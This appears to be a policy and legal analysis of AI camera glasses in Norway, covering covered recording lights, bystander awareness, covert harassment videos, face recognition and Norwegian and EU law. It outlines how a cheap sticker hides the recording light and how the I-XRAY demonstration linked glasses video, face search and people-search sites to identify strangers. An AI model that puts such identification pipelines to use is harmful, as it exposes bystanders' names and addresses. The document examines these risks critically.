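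The change Meta announced in August doesn't deal with every way of hiding the light. Over the summer, the journalist Karissa Bell tried cheap covers that online sellers market as privacy accessories, and she called them "surprisingly effective" in Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*. Outdoors the light on her glasses was undetectable, and Meta's tamper warning never appeared, according to The Next Web's *A $2 sticker defeats the one feature holding Meta’s ‘pervert glasses’ together*. The announcement was about when the glasses check the light and did not mention covers that the check fails to detect. Kuo, writing the day after, still counted these covers as a weakness.

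Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, said that "only a tiny minority" try to get around the protections. The company also told CBS News that firms offering to disable the recording light had shut down (*Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*, 2026). Most owners probably do leave the light alone, but those who cover it are disproportionately people bystanders have reason to fear, so a small share of owners could account for much of the harm. Meta has not disclosed how many tampering attempts it has detected, so outsiders can't check Himel's claim.

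Devices may be able to signal recording more reliably. Apple filed a US patent application, published on 13 August, for a device that plays a sound when it captures something and uses a separate, protected microphone to confirm that the sound played. A patent application is far from a product, though, and Meta may be taking a different approach. Two days after the July update, the Financial Times reported that the company was building a prototype that photographs the wearer's surroundings every few seconds, with no plan to turn the light on, according to Reeves (2026). Meta could still change this before any launch. Signalling constant capture is difficult, however, because people soon stop learning anything from a light that blinks all day.

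### Whether bystanders notice the light

Even when the small white recording light comes on, a bystander has to see it and know what it means. Both sides seem more confident about this than the evidence warrants. Meta told CNN that the light makes it "clear to others that the device is recording", in a statement quoted by ABC 17 News. TechRadar reported that a German privacy agency has called the light "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight.

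Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* draws on YouTube videos in which users found the recording light on Ray-Ban Metas hard to notice by day and easier at night. Many bystanders didn't know what the light was for, since it lacked the blinking red that people associate with recording. One user liked the glasses for "how sneaky they are". People who post videos about their gadgets aren't typical users, but they have little reason to exaggerate the light's faults.

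A more recent study, *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, interviewed 15 people who wear camera glasses. They said that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could keep others from noticing or understanding the recording light, and that they then had to explain it themselves. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that these are wearers' accounts and do not directly measure how often bystanders notice the light.

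*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study of bystanders by Koelle and colleagues, which also found that ordinary status lights were often too subtle to inform people. Participants strongly preferred a physical shutter over the lens because they could see that the camera was blocked. If a light fails or the wearer covers it, bystanders wrongly conclude that they are not being recorded, whereas a shutter that sticks closed stops the wearer from filming.

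Even people who notice the recording light may not know what it means. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) reports interviews with users of Snapchat's camera glasses, one of whom said that people in most of his clips were asking, "What's that light?" They had seen the light but didn't know it meant a camera. Meta is now trying to teach the public, and Kuo describes a billboard in Los Angeles that explains the light to passers-by. Such a campaign could work over time, much as people learned what the red lamp on a video camera meant. But it makes people who never bought the glasses responsible for learning the signal and continuing to watch for it.

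None of these studies measured how often people in a real public place notice the light. A simple experiment could test both Meta's claim and its critics' claim. A researcher wearing the glasses with the light blinking would walk past people in a park, and a colleague would then ask them whether anyone had just filmed them. They would repeat this in sunshine and in shade, at two metres and at ten, and with a person holding up a phone for comparison. Many people probably miss the light, especially outdoors, but no one can say what share without such a test.

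### What a person could do with a warning

The argument's last claim is that people who don't notice a camera lose the chance to object or move away. How useful that chance is depends on where they are. A sunbather who spots a blinking light can move her towel or ask the wearer to stop. A patient in a waiting room would have to give up the appointment to get out of view, and a pupil can't walk out of class. A child at nursery may not understand what the light means.

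The missing warning matters most in open places such as parks and beaches, where people could have acted on it. In a clinic or a school, people couldn't get away from the camera even if the recording light worked perfectly, and the stronger objection is that they never agreed to be recorded. This has some bearing on the government's list, because Micaelsen's stated reason, that people don't know they are being recorded, applies more to parks than to classrooms, even though far more people would accept a ban in classrooms.

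People sometimes have good reasons to record secretly, for instance to document threats or abuse. A warning that alerts everyone would also alert the person making the threats. That doesn't justify filming strangers on a beach, but it means that secrecy is a poor test of whether a recording is wrong.

### The Sydney study

The figures that news outlets quote most often about covert filming with glasses come from Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston, researchers at the University of Sydney. For *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*, a preprint published in August, they collected 350 public Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. They searched for hashtags and keywords used by "pick-up artists", men who film themselves approaching women and post the videos. They included only videos that showed an unsolicited approach to a woman in a public or semi-public setting, according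 to 404 Media.

The researchers then classified what happened in the videos, including whether men persisted after a woman had shown discomfort or refused. The University of Sydney's own account, *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026), reports that about 60% of the interactions in a subset of covert videos shot from the man's point of view counted as potential harassment. It also reports that viewers abused the woman in the comments on about 43% of the videos analysed, and some revealed her personal details. The university describes the findings as early.

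News reports differ on what the 60% refers to. Fortune gave it as a share of the whole collection of more than 350 videos, while Women's Agenda's *Smart glasses are giving men a new way to harass women* applied it only to the covert ones, as the university does. The university's account doesn't say how many videos were covert. If 100 were, 60% of them would be about 17% of the whole collection. If 300 were, it would be just over half.

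Neither figure shows what share of wearers film people secretly, because the researchers searched specifically for pick-up videos. That was the right way to study how these men work, but the sample leaves out people who film secretly and never post the result, as well as people who use the glasses only for things like listening to podcasts. It also includes clips that looked staged, in which the woman may have known about the camera. The researchers kept these because they often couldn't tell whether a clip was staged, and because they thought staged clips might help make such behaviour seem normal.

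The paper's most relevant result for a law on glasses is that, within its sample, harassment was more severe when the filming seemed more covert. This could be because hidden cameras embolden people, or because men who intend to behave badly have more reason to hide the camera. Some of those men would presumably have behaved just as badly with a phone in a shirt pocket. The researchers also had to judge from the footage how much the women knew about the filming.

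The study does establish that this kind of filming happens in many of the places on the Norwegian government's list. Men filmed women at work, at the gym and in swimwear at the beach. Much of the footage looks like ordinary conversation unless the viewer pays attention to the woman's reaction, so the researchers think platforms' moderation is unlikely to catch it.

### Cases in Norway

Documented Norwegian cases are harder to find. When NTB reported on the glasses in mid-October, Digi.no linked to cases in Paris and Brussels where wearers had secretly filmed women and girls, but it named no Norwegian cases. The best-known Norwegian example, a live-streamed nappy change, was a hypothetical from a Centre Party politician.

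The lack of Norwegian examples is weak evidence that the problem is small in Norway. Victims of secret filming usually learn of it only if someone publishes the clip and someone else recognises them. The women filmed in Brussels presumably didn't know until the videos surfaced. Opticians in Norway had also been selling the glasses for only a short time. Still, the government would have a stronger case for restricting what people wear in public places if it could point to incidents in Norway. The ministry could ask the police and the Data Protection Authority about complaints before it presents the bill.

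### "Make their recording obvious"

On 13 October, eight days after Micaelsen's announcement, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its first statement on smart glasses. The board brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries, and Norway's authority takes part without a vote. The French regulator, CNIL, had pushed for work at the European level after a survey found public concern about the glasses, according to its *Smart glasses*.

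The board's chair, Anu Talus, said that smart glasses "should make their recording obvious", in a release that Europrivacy (2026) reproduces. She said warnings should be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date", and wanted them in public spaces too. She considered the risks greater in hospitals, schools and workplaces, and when wearers share recordings on social networks. The statement is preliminary guidance for users, makers and service providers, and the release doesn't call for a ban.

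Talus gave examples of what makers could do: bright lights, sounds, spoken cues, notifications on bystanders' phones and distinctive designs. A sound reaches people who are facing the other way, but not those wearing headphones. A notification could reach people wearing headphones, but only if they carry a phone that can receive it and look at it in time. A distinctive frame would show that the glasses contain a camera, whether or not it was running, and would also help museum guards enforce a ban. Makers have a reason to resist distinctive frames, because ordinary-looking glasses sell better. Google's Glass, which went on sale in 2013, was easy to tell apart from ordinary glasses, and its wearers met a good deal of hostility.

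Along with the statement, the board published *The connected gaze*, a report it had commissioned from a digital sociologist. The report draws on interviews with users and non-users and doesn't represent the board's official position. It found that people sometimes use smart glasses to watch one another and gather evidence, and that some people handle the devices much better than others, which gives them power over those they record. A clear warning would reduce that power but not remove it, because the wearer would still decide when to film and what to keep.

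Meta could perhaps add sounds and phone notifications to existing glasses through an update, as it did with the checks on the light, but an update can't enlarge the light or change the frame. Even if next year's models fully met Talus's standard, the pairs Norwegians have already bought would still have their small white light.

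## Face recognition and what happens to the recordings

A recording light can show a bather that a camera is running, but not whether software is matching her face to a name or whether the picture will reach a company's servers. AI adds both possibilities to a worn camera, and both can harm someone who knew she was being filmed. For example, a man could take her picture with her permission and later use face recognition to find out where she lives.

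### How a face becomes a name

Face recognition is software that matches a face in an image to a named person. It usually works in four steps:

1. The software finds a face in the picture and crops it.
2. A neural network turns the crop into a template, also called a faceprint, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its makers have trained it so that two photos of the same person give similar lists.
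3. The software compares the new template with the templates in a database and gives each pair a score.
4. If the best score is above a threshold, the software shows the name that belongs to that template.

A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors *a* and *b*: *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). A score near 1 means that the faces are very alike. Raising the score required for a match makes the software misidentify fewer strangers, but it also fails more often to recognise people in sunglasses or poor light.

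False matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If it compares a passer-by with 200 of the wearer's friends, the chance of a false match is about 0.02%. If it compares her with 5.6 million people, roughly the population of Norway, it will return five or six wrong names on average. A maker can raise the threshold for a match or show several candidates and let the wearer choose, which may be good enough for someone who only wants to know who is sitting at the next table.

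Once the wearer knows someone's name, they can often find that person's address easily, because Norwegian online directories list the home addresses and phone numbers of many residents. People are not told when someone runs their face through a search engine. Norway's tax lists are a better model, because anyone who looks up a neighbour's income has to log in first, and the neighbour can see who looked.

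### The I-XRAY demonstration

In the autumn of 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined these steps in a project called I-XRAY. They used ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses to stream video to Instagram. A program on a computer picked faces out of the stream and sent them to PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, which returned web pages with photos of similar faces. A large language model worked out a likely name from those pages. The program then looked up the name on American people-search sites, which publish addresses, phone numbers and relatives, and sent the results to an app on the wearer's phone.

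The students tried it on strangers on Boston's public transport and greeted some of them as if they had met before. They did not release the code, and they published instructions for people to remove themselves from the databases they had used. Their video shows that the method could work with products anyone could buy. It gives no error rate, since a demonstration features the successes.

Meta replied, correctly, that its glasses had no face recognition and that the students' software would work with a photo from any camera. The glasses gave the students a clear view of a stranger's face at talking distance without a raised phone, but the identification happened elsewhere. A ban on the glasses would make the first picture harder to take and leave in place the tools that identify people from photos.

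The same method might find fewer people in Norway. Well-known consumer face search tools usually skip social media and collect photos from other public websites, such as newspapers, according to the NRK article *Frykter smartbriller snart kan gjenkjenne deg på gata* (Lerø and Günther, 2026). A teacher whose photo is on the school's website may therefore be easier to identify than a student who posts only on Instagram.

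Joining the services has probably become easier since 2024, because AI agents can now browse websites and write programs. *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta made its agent, Muse, the main focus of its September conference. A company can train its agent to refuse to look up a stranger's address, but that does little to stop people who use other software.

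### What Meta has built and what it has released

Meta's glasses do not come with a function that names strangers. The company denied in August that they had face recognition, Lerø and Günther reported. But the glasses' assistant can read text, so it may be able to read a conference name badge, and a wearer can upload a photo to a face search engine afterwards.

Meta has nevertheless done a good deal of work on the function. In February the New York Times reported that the company planned to add it to the glasses. In early June *Wired* and an independent security researcher who publishes as Buchodi found code for it in the phone app that the glasses depend on. Meta called the function NameTag internally. According to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026), Buchodi described a complete but dormant system with three AI models, a biometric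 database and a notification that read "Person Recognized".

PhoneArena's *Why you should be worried about Meta’s hidden feature* explains that one model detected a face, another cropped it, and a third compared it with faceprints on the phone. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, core parts of the function had been in the app since January, but it did not appear to be switched on. Techopedia reported that Meta responded that it had not released the function, had made no final decision and was not building a central database.

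Meta removed the code within days. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited the public outcry in *VICTORY*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta denied any link between the timing and *Wired*'s report.

The face recognition code was real and extensive, but it sat unused in a phone app. Some critics wrongly treat the episode as proof that Meta's glasses already recognised people, while Meta's August denial could leave the impression that there was nothing to find. Removing the code doesn't rule out adding face recognition later, and a bystander would see no difference if that happened. Ida Thorsrud, the lawyer who called for a ban in July, told NRK that Meta could introduce it with a software update.

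Meta has experience with face recognition on a much larger scale. Facebook used to suggest names for people in its users' photos. When the company closed that system in 2021, it said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. According to the New York Times' sources, one option Meta has considered is for the glasses to recognise people who have public accounts on its platforms. NRK's journalists thought this would make the function very powerful, and they are surely right, because the glasses would draw on photos that other consumer tools tend to miss.

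Meta has also been testing always-on glasses, as Constantin reported in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (2026). It has filed a patent for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses*, though companies patent many things they never sell. If Meta did combine continuous capture with face recognition, a wearer could end the day with a list of everyone he had passed, including people he had no interest in at the time.

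### Recognising only people the wearer knows

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has made the best case for face recognition. In a July interview reported in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room with them. "They're not asking for a global central database of faces," he said. They wanted to know which of the people they knew were there. He said a group for veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar, because its members often struggle to remember who they are talking to and how they know them.

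These are serious benefits, and a small database of friends carries less risk than one of everybody. It would have few false matches and would not give the wearer a stranger's name. But the software can't distinguish friends from strangers until it has analyzed their faces. To find a blind woman's brother in a café, it has to make a template of each face in view, or at least of enough faces to find his, and compare them with the ones she has saved, even though the other guests haven't consented.

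How much this matters depends on whether the software keeps the faces that don't match. If it deletes their templates within a second, most people in the café lose very little privacy. But NameTag apparently stored unrecognised faces on the phone, Constantin reports. A wearer could then recognise a stranger he had seen a week earlier, even without knowing her name. Techopedia reports that the app's draft text invited users to "remember the people you met", which suggests that it was meant as a memory aid for anyone, as well as a tool for blind people.

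A narrow version for blind users could require each friend to agree before the wearer saved their face, and could delete every other template immediately. Bosworth didn't promise either in the remarks that Hutchinson quotes. Legislators who want to protect this use but not allow other face recognition would have to write those conditions into the law.

### What the company keeps, and who looks at it

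Identifying someone by face recognition takes only a moment. The other concern is what happens to the pictures and sound afterwards, which depends largely on the route they take from the glasses.

Meta told The Verge in 2025 that it doesn't train its AI on photos that stay in the phone's gallery. But the company told TechCrunch in October 2024 that it may use pictures from the United States and Canada to improve its AI if the glasses send them to the assistant.

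Meta is less restrictive with sound. Under terms it announced to owners in April 2025, it keeps recordings of what people say to the voice assistant for up to a year by default. Owners can delete recordings one by one, but they can't use the assistant without letting Meta store them.

Meta announced in spring 2025 that it would train its models in Europe on public posts and people's conversations with its assistant, and it offered users a form for objecting. The form does little to help a woman who is standing behind a statue in the Vigeland Park when a visitor asks their AI glasses who made it, because she doesn't know that the picture exists. Even if she asked Meta to delete every picture of her, the company would have trouble finding them without running face recognition on its users' images.

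People may also see the pictures. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten interviewed workers in Nairobi who reviewed and labelled material from the glasses for Sama, a company Meta had hired. Labelling means describing what an image contains so that an AI model can learn from it. The workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards. They did not think everyone in the clips knew that anyone would watch.

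Meta replied that, like many other companies, it sometimes has contractors review what people share with its assistant so that it can improve the product. It said it first filters the material to protect privacy, for example by blurring faces. The workers said the blurring sometimes failed. We can't tell from their accounts how common such clips are, because they spoke anonymously and nobody outside has counted. But both Meta and the workers say that people review some of the material, and any filter that handles huge numbers of images will miss some faces.

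A ban on use in selected places would do little about this, because the most intimate scenes the workers described took place largely in homes, where the Norwegian government intends to leave the glasses legal. The ban would give bystanders in the listed places some protection by preventing new pictures there. Rules on how long Meta may store pictures, and who may see them, would protect people wherever the glasses are used.

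### Three proposals to ban the function

Norwegian politicians and regulators have also considered forbidding identification itself, and three versions of such a ban have been part of the debate.

Tung's idea from August was the least developed. Rennolds reports in *Norway moves to tighten rules on the use of smart glasses* that Tung mentioned a ban on recognising other people in public spaces only as an example of stricter regulation. She did not say whether the ban would cover friends who had agreed to be recognised, or a search that the wearer runs at home on a picture taken in the street.

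The Consumer Council had earlier asked the government for a national ban on commercial face recognition. In July Finn Myrstad said the authorities should study a ban on both the glasses and this kind of face recognition as soon as possible, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbrukerrådet*. In August he told NRK that Meta obviously intended to introduce the function and that private life in public places would "die out completely". "Completely" is probably too strong, since even a good system fails to recognise people whose photos it doesn't have, but what *Wired* found in the app gives better support to his view of where things are heading.

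The Data Protection Authority has proposed the widest ban. In its 2025 response to the government's draft AI law, it called for a general ban on remote biometric identification, whatever the purpose. The term means identifying people "without their participation, usually at a distance" by comparing them with a reference database (translation from Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*). The Authority based its argument on the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights and the Norwegian constitution. It also warned of consequences for freedom of expression and assembly. People may well stay away from a demonstration if they expect cameras to identify everyone there.

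None of the three is a finished legal text, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Case | Tung: other people in public spaces | Consumer Council: commercial face recognition | Data Protection Authority: remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta releases a function that names strangers | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A blind woman's glasses name her brother, who has agreed | Banned in public, unless exempt | Probably banned if a company supplies the function | Unclear: he agreed, but takes no active part |
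| A student builds I-XRAY at home from free software | Banned if used in public | Probably not banned | Banned |
| A wearer photographs a stranger in a park and searches for her face at home | Unclear | The search service is banned | Banned |
| The police scan a crowd for a suspect | Unclear | Not banned | Banned |

The blind woman and her brother are the difficult case for all three. An exception for people who have agreed to be recognised would help him, but the law would still have to allow a brief scan of everyone else in the café.

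A ban on a function has one practical advantage over a ban on wearing the glasses, because a regulator can examine the product and nobody has to inspect visitors at the entrance to a park. Buchodi and *Wired* found NameTag by reading the code of an app that anyone could download. If Meta did the matching on its own servers instead, outsiders would find it much harder to check, and the regulator would need the power to demand access.

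Such a ban would do least to stop people who build their own tools, because they already have a camera and can get face recognition software for free. It would still matter, since a button in an app with more than 50 million downloads would make identification available to people who would never write a program to do it.

### How far European law already reaches

The Norwegian ministry has assumed that remote biometric identification is illegal today, according to Biometric Update. The Data Protection Authority replied that there could be borderline cases and wanted an explicit ban. Two relevant European laws each leave some of those cases open.

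Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU data protection regulation that also applies in Norway, forbids processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. An ordinary photo doesn't count as biometric data under this rule until software turns the face into a template to identify someone. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which a stranger in a park hasn't given. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but posting a photo on an open profile is hardly the same as publishing a face template.

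A company would therefore struggle to run a service for naming strangers legally in Norway. The law is less clear if the matching happens on the wearer's own phone, as it did in NameTag. Meta might argue that the wearer was doing the processing, and the GDPR's household exemption means the regulation doesn't apply to purely personal use. Keeping faceprints on the phone is sensible because it protects them from a breach of Meta's servers, but it could also make it harder to hold Meta responsible.

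Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the police, and anyone acting for them, from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person. The ban does not cover a private citizen who uses glasses to identify a fellow passenger. The Act's duties for users also do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

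Another part of Article 5, more relevant to AI glasses, forbids AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. That could threaten the kind of search engine I-XRAY depended on. It may not stop Meta from using its own members' profile pictures, because the company already has them and wouldn't need to scrape the internet. Remote biometric identification systems that Article 5 doesn't ban generally count as high-risk, so their makers must meet strict requirements.

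The AI Act also won't bind anyone in Norway until the country adopts it. As an EEA country, Norway takes on EU single-market rules through the EEA Agreement and its own legislation. In March 2025 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance aimed to have a Norwegian act in force from late summer 2026, with the communications authority, Nkom, coordinating supervision. The rules were still not in place in July 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet* reported that Line Coll, who heads the Data Protection Authority, objected that month to shops selling AI glasses before there were rules on face recognition, among other things. She also found it "a little passive and reactive" to answer every concern by saying that existing rules apply.

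### A photo taken somewhere else

Suppose the temporary ban covers Huk, a beach in Oslo, but not the bus to the beach. A man wearing AI glasses photographs a woman on the bus, takes the glasses off at the beach and runs her face through a search engine at home. He has obeyed the ban and may still have found her name and address. He could also have done this with a phone photo taken at the beach, because the ban would not cover phones.

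A person's face looks much the same everywhere, so one good picture is enough for software to recognise them elsewhere. Once it has made a template of a woman's face from a picture taken on a bus, it can recognise her in a photo taken at a shopping centre or a concert a year later. To prevent this by regulating places, the government would have to include nearly every place where people see each other's faces. That would amount to the total ban on public use that it has avoided proposing.

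The ban could still protect people in the most sensitive places. A stranger who learns a woman's name in the waiting room of a psychiatric clinic also learns something about her health, which he wouldn't if he identified her on a bus. Keeping the glasses out of the clinic makes it harder to connect her name with her visit, even if someone could identify her elsewhere. This is a good reason to include clinics in the ban, but it applies much less to parks. For parks and beaches, banning the face search itself would do more to protect her name and address, because it would also cover a picture taken on the bus.

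## What Norwegian law already forbids

Norway has no statute on AI glasses, but several general laws apply to what wearers do with them. Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister until September, relied on those laws when she refused a ban in July. In August the government still saw no need for new national rules, Digi.no reported. Suppose a man wears AI glasses to Huk, a beach in Oslo. He asks the assistant about the people near him, films a woman sunbathing, keeps the clip and posts it on Instagram that evening. Most of the existing rules apply only to the posting.

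### The main rules

The criminal penalties in the table come from the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Penal Code* (2005), as in force on 1 January 2025.

| Rule | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, through the Personal Data Act | Handling data about identifiable people without a legal basis, unless the use is purely personal | Orders and fines from the Data Protection Authority |
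| Copyright Act, section 104 | Publishing a picture of someone without consent, with some exceptions | Fine, and possibly compensation to the person shown |
| Penal Code, section 205 | Secretly recording a conversation between other people | Fine or up to 2 years in prison |
| Penal Code, section 266 | Violating someone's peace through frightening, harassing or other reckless behaviour | Fine or up to 2 years in prison |
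| Penal Code, section 266a | Repeatedly threatening, following, watching or contacting someone in a way likely to cause fear | Up to 4 years in prison |
| Penal Code, section 267 | Violating someone's privacy through a public communication | Fine or up to 1 year in prison |
| Penal Code, section 267a | Sharing an offensive or obviously private picture, film or sound recording | Fine or up to 1 year in prison; up to 2 years in serious cases (section 267b) |

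The crimes in the table generally require intent, but section 267a also covers gross negligence, with a maximum sentence of six months. Sections 205 and 267a apply only when the person had no good justification, so someone who records or shares something to expose a wrong may not be breaking them.

### Wearing the glasses and asking a question

Norwegian law does not forbid wearing AI glasses on a beach, even when they are switched on. The owner of a private gym could tell a wearer to take them off or leave, and a wearer who refused to leave would risk a fine under section 268 of the Penal Code. An open beach usually has nobody at the entrance to make that demand.

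A man wearing Meta's AI glasses asks the assistant what game the people beside him are playing. The glasses take a picture and send it to Meta's servers. The man can probably rely on the GDPR's household exemption, because he only wants an answer for himself. Meta can't, because the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means of processing personal data for private use. Meta therefore needs a legal basis for handling the picture and may keep it no longer than necessary.

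In Digi.no's *Forskere om smartbriller* (2026), Johan Sæbø, a professor of information systems at the University of Oslo, says that sending such a picture out of Norway without consent may be illegal, though he adds that he is not a lawyer. Consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and Meta could instead claim a "legitimate interest" in answering its customer's question. That basis holds only if the interests of the people in the picture don't outweigh Meta's. Blurring their faces would help Meta's case, but their not knowing about the picture would hurt it. No Norwegian court appears to have decided the question.

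Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally leads any case against it. Norway's Data Protection Authority can act on its own when a matter is urgent, as it did in July 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians by tracking their behaviour on Facebook and Instagram. From August it fined the company a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. The Authority therefore has real power over what Meta does with a picture taken with its glasses, but much less over the person who took it.

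If he had asked who the people were, and the glasses could tell him, the stricter rules on biometric data in Article 9 of the GDPR would also apply to Meta.

### Filming the sunbather

The man now presses the button on the frame and films the woman for 30 seconds. Norwegian law does not generally forbid filming an adult in a public place without her consent. Sæbø made the same point about photographs. Oslo tingrett's *Fotomodell saken* (2013), a case about a model on a magazine cover, also records an argument that people can't refuse to be photographed but can stop publication by withholding their consent.

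Sound is the first exception. If the woman is talking to a friend and the man secretly records them, he may break section 205, because he has no part in the conversation. The rule does not mention any particular device, so it covers glasses, phones and earbuds. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warns that advanced microphones can pick up such conversations in the background. Intent matters, however, so if he films the waves and also records his neighbours' chatter, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he meant to record them.

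Section 205 also does not protect the women in the pick-up videos that the Sydney researchers studied. Norwegians may record conversations they take part in, so a man who walks up to a woman and secretly records their exchange does not violate the section. The law treats him more leniently than a man who records two strangers talking nearby, although many women would find the first man's behaviour worse.

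The man's behaviour around the filming can also be a crime. Section 266 would fit if he follows the woman along the beach or keeps filming at close range after she tells him to stop. Section 266a may apply if he comes back day after day to watch her. A single clip that she never notices fits neither section well, because nothing has visibly disturbed her. Secret filming in a changing room would give the police a much stronger case.

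*Høringsnotat om endringer i straffeloven* (2018), a consultation paper from Lovavdelingen, the justice ministry's legislation department, lists further rules that protect people from sexual conduct: section 298 on sexually offensive behaviour, section 305 on such behaviour towards children under 16, and section 311 on images that sexualise children. Section 311 matters most here, because making or possessing such an image is a crime even if nobody else sees it. If the person on the towel were a child and the man filmed her in a sexualised way, he would break the law as soon as he started filming.

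The Penal Code offers very little protection against an ordinary clip of an adult in a swimsuit if the clip doesn't include her conversation and there is no harassment. The remaining law that might apply is the GDPR, which covers recording as well as publishing.

### The household exemption and the Ryneš ruling

Article 2 of the GDPR exempts a private individual's "purely personal or household activity", as does section 2 of Norway's Personal Data Act. *Kapittel 6 Menneskerettigheter*, a Norwegian textbook chapter, gives a private address book as an example. The exemption is harder to apply to a clip of a stranger, because the stranger has no relationship with the person who holds the clip.

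The leading judgment concerns a camera that František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, mounted under the eaves of his house after someone had repeatedly attacked it. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and stored the video on a hard disk. One night in 2007, someone broke a window with a catapult, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the rules.

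In December 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-212/13 that Ryneš could not rely on the household exemption. His camera at least partly covered a public space and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting of the person processing the data". The Court was interpreting the 1995 data protection directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption in nearly the same words.

Read literally, that reasoning applies to the beach, because glasses worn in public always film outwards from the wearer's private setting. The man would then need a legal basis for filming the sunbather, and she could ask him to delete the clip and complain to the Data Protection Authority.

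There are good reasons to doubt such a broad reading. Ryneš had a fixed surveillance camera that recorded everyone who passed, while the man at Huk recorded one clip. If filming in public were enough to lose the exemption, a mother who films her son's first swim would have GDPR duties towards everyone in the background. Few people think the EU meant that, and regulators don't enforce the GDPR that way.

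Regulators emphasise different things. Luxembourg's data protection authority compares the glasses with CCTV and points out that the GDPR applies when they film identifiable people. Poland's regulator, in UODO's *Inteligentne okulary*, sees a serious threat to privacy because the glasses can capture everything the wearer sees, while a phone captures only what its owner chooses to film. Sweden's regulator treats the glasses much like phones and thinks the GDPR becomes relevant when users share footage with a wider audience, according to the law firm Noerr's comparison, *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. The EDPB starts from the rule that the GDPR applies and notes the exemption in a footnote. Its statement is non-binding guidance, as B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) reported.

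Norway's Data Protection Authority published its own guidance on the glasses in the summer, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Guidance can help wearers behave well, but only a court or a new law can settle how far the exemption extends.

The most plausible place to draw the line is between occasional filming and systematic recording. The man's single clip probably falls under the exemption as long as he keeps it to himself. If he wore the glasses every day to log who came and went on his street, his case would be much closer to Ryneš. Glasses that photograph the surroundings every few seconds, like the prototype Meta is reportedly building, might turn ordinary wearers into systematic recorders without their choosing it.

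Losing the exemption would not make a recording illegal either. The Court accepted that authorities could take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his property and family. The man on the beach has a weaker interest, and filming in secret weakens it further. A tourist who films the fjord, however, would face little legal risk.

### Keeping the clip

If the household exemption covered the man's filming, it probably also covers storing the clip on his phone, however long he keeps it. In that case, the woman has no right under the GDPR to demand that he delete it, and the Data Protection Authority has no power to order him to. If he backs it up to a commercial cloud service, the provider has its own duties, such as keeping the file secure.

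Filming an adult on a beach isn't a crime, so the police can do little at this stage, even if a woman sees the light blink and calls them. They normally need reasonable suspicion of an offence that carries a prison sentence before they can search someone's belongings.

Human rights law may give her a better argument. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life after a photographer at a clinic took pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' consent and refused to hand over the negatives, even though nobody had published the pictures. The European Convention on Human Rights has the force of law in Norway, so a Norwegian court would have to take the judgment into account. But a clinic is more private than a beach, and a lawsuit over a 30-second clip would be long and its outcome uncertain.

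### Posting it

When the man posts the clip on his open Instagram profile that evening, he can no longer claim purely personal use. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered the case of Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. It ruled that the household exemption did not apply because anyone could watch the video. The man therefore needs a legal basis for the beach video, and the woman can complain to the Data Protection Authority.

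He has probably also broken section 104 of the Copyright Act, which gives people a right to their own image. It forbids reproducing or publicly showing a photograph of a person without that person's consent, and Norwegian lawyers generally apply it to film too. The main exceptions cover three kinds of picture:

- pictures of current and general interest
- pictures in which the person matters less than the main subject
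- pictures of gatherings, outdoor processions or events of general interest

The sunbather is the main subject of the clip, and the clip has no news value. A wide shot of a crowded beach where she is one small figure among 200 would normally be legal to post. *Kapittel 6 Menneskerettigheter* notes that section 104 allows somewhat more publication than the GDPR alone would, because the Personal Data Act does not apply where another statute provides otherwise.

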